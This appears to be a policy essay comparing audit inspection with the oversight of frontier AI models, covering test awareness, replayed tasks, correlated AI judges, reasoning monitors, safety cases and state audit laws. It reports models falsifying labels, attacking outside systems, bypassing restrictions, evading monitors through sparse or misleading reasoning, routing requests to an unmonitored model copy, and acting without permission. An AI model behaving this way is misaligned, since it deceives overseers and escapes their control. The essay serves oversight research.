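Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour by suppressing the internal signals of that awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeating its tests. According to the result quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while other results changed little. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with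 real users.

Newer models mention being tested more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At the same high reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

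In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo thinks that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days.

The effect of test awareness on the falsification rate depends on how much of that awareness goes unexpressed. Suppose Astra expressed suspicion in 41% of the 10,000 runs and falsified no labels in those runs. All 17 cases would then come from the other 5,900 runs, and the rate there would be 0.29% instead of 0.17%, which is still very low. But if Astra silently recognised the test in 99% of runs and falsified no labels in any of them, the rate in the remaining 1% would be 17%.

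Silent recognition of tests does seem to be common. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that internal signals clearly indicated awareness of being tested in 6.8% of turns in test conversations, but the model expressed it in only 0.3%. Someone who read only the text would have missed about 96% of the turns with clear signals. The internal signals may be wrong, and in another 9.4% of turns they were ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its later model, Mythos 5, also had significant rates of awareness that it did not always express.

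Developers can at least check whether a model mentions tests more often in safety evaluations than in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for a new model, except on an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. It cautions that a model's not mentioning a test is not evidence that the model is unaware of it.

### Testing with real work

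More realistic tests should help, but only up to a point. A model may recognise a test from its environment or from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates the two using tasks from AISI's own everyday use of the coding agent Claude Code. Developers can make an artificial environment more convincing. But people seldom give models tasks that offer the chance to do something catastrophic, so a model may reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, which may make the gravest risks the hardest to test realistically.

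OpenAI tried to get closer to real use by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn with simulated tools. Even so, Astra's reasoning suggested it was aware of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. An AI judge shown an original and a replay by Astra mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

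PCAOB inspectors mostly avoid this problem because they read work that the firm has already finished. Reviewers of AI can do the same by sampling logs of real use, since a model's ability to recognise tests can't change work it has already done. But, as in auditing, the harm may have happened before the review.

Logs also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that evaluations before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access.

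### What one finding reveals about other copies

A large audit firm has hundreds of teams, each with its own habits, whereas an AI developer may run many thousands of copies of a model, all with the same weights (the numbers that determine how it responds). If one copy has a fault, every copy has the same tendency in the same situation, and retraining can correct them all at once. In this respect, a finding about an AI system is more useful than a finding about one audit team.

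A finding applies less reliably to other situations, even for the same model. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks with internet access that seemed accidental. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs (0.4%). A reviewer who saw only the second set of runs would have badly underestimated how often Astra did so in the first.

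A random sample of a model's work can give a fair estimate of its fault rate even though every copy shares the same weights, but the estimate holds only for the mix of tasks in the sample. If a new kind of request triggers a fault, every copy will have it on the same day. Audit teams rarely all start making the same mistake at once, so last month's clean sample is better evidence about next month for an audit firm than for an AI model.

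Even without such a change, a large clean sample may not rule out many serious cases. The highest severity level in OpenAI's monitor is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor found none in Astra's 54,218 replayed tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about one in 18,000, or 55 cases in a million tasks, even if the monitor never misses one. The tasks also came from OpenAI's staff, whose requests may differ a good deal from customers' requests.

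### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use several AI judges in the hope that one will catch what another misses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten such judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. They concluded that the ten give about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

The design effect for correlated audits gives the same answer. With a correlation of 0.21, 10 judges are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. Adding more judges soon helps little, because 100 would be equivalent to only about 4.6 independent judges, and the limit is about 4.8.

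Correlated errors can also greatly increase the share of faults that judges miss. If two judges each miss 10% of faults and their errors are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.21, about 2.9% do (0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9). Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only because the calculation ignored shared errors.

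Better models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that comes from being accurate. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The researchers warn that people may come to rely more on AI reviewers as the reviewers' blind spots become more alike and harder to notice.

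A judge can also share mistakes with the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each company to grade other models' answers. When the judge and the graded model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it right. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

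This matters because developers often use their own models as reviewers. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in many of its tests of Astra, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for using evaluators largely from the same model family as the model under test. It is unclear how far results about wrong answers apply to misbehaviour, since two models can share a false belief about chemistry without both overlooking sabotage.

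Choosing a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when run at higher effort. Some of these may not be plain errors, since the human graders sometimes disagreed or followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, but if so, the judges all missed the same conventions.

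The random human checks described in the previous section can measure these shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring them separately for each pair of judge and judged model, so a developer that replaces either one should repeat the checks.

### What corresponds to a fine

Inspection can deter an audit firm because the firm has money and a reputation to lose. A model has no money, and a developer that finds a fault corrects it by retraining the model. This is more like a firm learning from an inspection than being deterred by a fine. Retraining can also improve the model's behavior where nobody will check it, provided the model learns the intended lesson.

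Astra provides some evidence that training against cheating can carry over beyond the training tasks. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks when training the model. To test whether this carried over, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking problems and planted an easier way to get the answer, which required attacking a system outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

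Training can penalise only the cheating that someone detects. A model may learn to stop cheating, or to cheat in ways that reviewers miss, and either would reduce the number of findings. OpenAI has a policy against rewarding or penalising a model in training for its written reasoning, or chain of thought, because the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning. According to *AI News*, an unofficial online post, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some training runs had accidentally broken this policy, and asked Apollo, METR and Redwood Research to review its analysis. The affected models showed no clear sign of damage. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on its reasoning.

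Auditors who fear inspection usually write more in the file, but telling an AI model that it will be monitored can make the evidence worse. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that saw only the reasoning.

Developers, unlike models, can lose money and the right to operate. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The cancellation had much the same effect as a refused licence, except that OpenAI made the decision itself.

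A developer that makes such decisions alone may fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives this as a reason for common rules. Competition increases what a developer gains by cutting corners, so the penalty must be larger to meet the deterrence condition. According to WSGR Data Advisor, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under California's AI safety law, and the arrangement in Illinois is similar.

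### Complete records that are harder to read

AI developers can record and examine far more than audit inspectors can. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that monitors all of Astra's tool use inside OpenAI. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. The responsible team is then expected to pause the work if it can't rule out a likely serious violation within another 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the model.

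With this system, the chance of inspection is close to 100%, so detection depends on whether the monitors recognise violations. People still see only what the monitors escalate, so they don't see violations that the monitors miss.

Developers can also repeat the work with a different model. OpenAI did roughly this when it gave Sol and Astra the same 54,218 conversations, whereas PCAOB inspectors can't send a different audit team back to the same client at the same moment. Comparisons between models are therefore much fairer than comparisons between audit firms with different clients, although the re-run is not exact because the tools are simulated.

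But a complete record is of limited use if it doesn't show why the model acted as it did. The written reasoning is often the best evidence of this, but OpenAI found that Astra's is shorter than Sol's, sometimes almost empty, and less likely to include incriminating information. For instance, where Sol wrote openly that it was bypassing a restriction on a coding task, Astra tended to describe the same workaround as ordinary good design.

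OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning when told to. It gave them questions along with instructions for their thinking, such as to write in lowercase or avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except a history question, its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still answered the question correctly. An audit file like that would be useless to an inspector, even though it was complete and genuine.

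OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly confined to misdeeds that need little reasoning. But Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI concludes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

OpenAI tests its monitors by planting faults. It gives a model a normal coding task and a secret sabotage task, deletes the secret instruction from the record, and asks the monitors to judge what remains. A program checks whether the sabotage succeeded, so OpenAI can calculate how often the monitors miss it. A sensitive monitor that was designed for the test and had access to the full record missed almost no successful sabotage. OpenAI's everyday system did worse, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the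 top-priority alert that pages security staff. In one case, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented the change as a permitted test. These tests measure only how well the monitors catch the faults that testers thought to plant.

Less readable reasoning also makes Astra's good results harder to interpret. In the replayed tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, a fall of 53%. OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour in this traffic by judging the model's reasoning. The count could therefore fall because Astra misbehaves less or because its reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour, much as the number of deficiencies found at EY could fall because audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious actions, it would have to miss 53% of Astra's for missed detections alone to explain the fall.

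That seems unlikely, because Astra also did better on tests that depend on what it did rather than what it wrote. It left the planted system alone and never tried to get around an AI reviewer that had blocked a command, while Sol tried to in 5% of runs. But a smaller loss of visibility could still account for part of the difference.

### Reviewing the developer

Developers have begun to apply process review to themselves, mainly through safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

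In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and incident investigations. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

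By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI's argument relies on several layers of protection, including isolated environments and monitoring. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 10,000. But a model clever enough to escape its environment may also be good at evading monitors, so the two could fail together much more often. A safety case that multiplied the two rates would be far too optimistic. OpenAI tests the isolation directly by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, which is better evidence than a written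 policy. Thezvi is unsure whether OpenAI's version of safety cases would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current practice.

Outside evaluators such as Apollo and AISI mostly examine staged work, not the developer's systems. Their independence is valuable, but the developer still decides much about their access. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning for only two of its three days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information.

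Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of large developers of frontier models. Each developer must pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the reports.

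This is mainly process review, so a developer could comply fully with its own safety framework and still have an unsafe model. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants took decades to agree on theirs, and Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how AI developers should work with outside assessors as nascent.

In California, by contrast, the governor signed one bill in September 2026 on how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law and another that creates a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version of the second bill set minimum standards for AI audits done under state laws, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The table compares these arrangements.

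| Arrangement | What reviewers examine | Who checks the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of Astra | Work: all tasks that use tools | OpenAI, partly by planting sabotage |
| Tests by Apollo and AISI | Work: mostly staged tasks | No regular inspector |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Systems, with test results as evidence | An internal group and a board committee |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Systems: legal compliance and internal controls | Rules on competence and conflicts, but apparently no inspector |
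| California's register | Neither: it concerns who may audit | A state agency that handles misconduct reports, in the bill as proposed |

### Who would inspect the auditors

California's proposed register comes closest to a second tier. Under the bill, as summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), the state's Government Operations Agency would enrol auditors and manage reports of misconduct. Managing such reports is complaint handling, and when an AI audit misses a hidden fault, people may have no reason to complain until the fault does damage.

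Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Its standards would need final government approval, and it could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole company, because poor security or bad decisions can make a safe model dangerous. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes such audits, makes the same case in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) and criticises existing state laws as weak.

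*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes grading audits by four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine more of the company. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For the next few years, a dishonest developer might therefore still receive a favourable audit report.

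*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes a board that would develop auditing methods and update them as the technology changes. Such a board could give Illinois the accepted standards it lacks. But the PCAOB also inspects auditors' files, and without similar inspections nobody will know whether AI auditors follow the standards.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. OpenAI has proposed that the first shared check between developers cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not settled what would count as passing. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements, and for state laws until Congress acts. Like the old peer review among audit firms, a body run by developers would have plenty of expertise but a weak incentive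 to fail its own members.

The most practical reason to doubt that the audit model will work for AI is the speed of AI development. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so an inspector on the PCAOB's much slower timetable would be checking the audit of a model that developers had long since replaced. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest continuous automated monitoring, new reviews after major changes, and conclusions that lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

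A second doubt arises because the developer hires and pays its auditor under the Illinois law, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Governments could avoid this conflict of interest by testing the most dangerous capabilities themselves, but they would need many more specialists and much deeper access to models.

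The hardest objection is that auditors, however honest, may be unable to tell whether a model is safe. An accountant can confirm a company's cash with its bank, but no outside party can confirm whether a model would behave differently if it were sure it wasn't being tested. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and this is more likely if auditors can examine a company's procedures thoroughly but its models only superficially.

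But an AI inspectorate would have two advantages over the PCAOB. The Illinois law requires audits only of large developers, so there may be only a handful a year. The inspectorate could review every audit, though it would still have to sample within each one. It could also repeat an auditor's tests on the same model and compare the results, which PCAOB inspectors can seldom do. This would require developers to keep each audited version of a model, with its settings and logs, and give the inspectors access to it.
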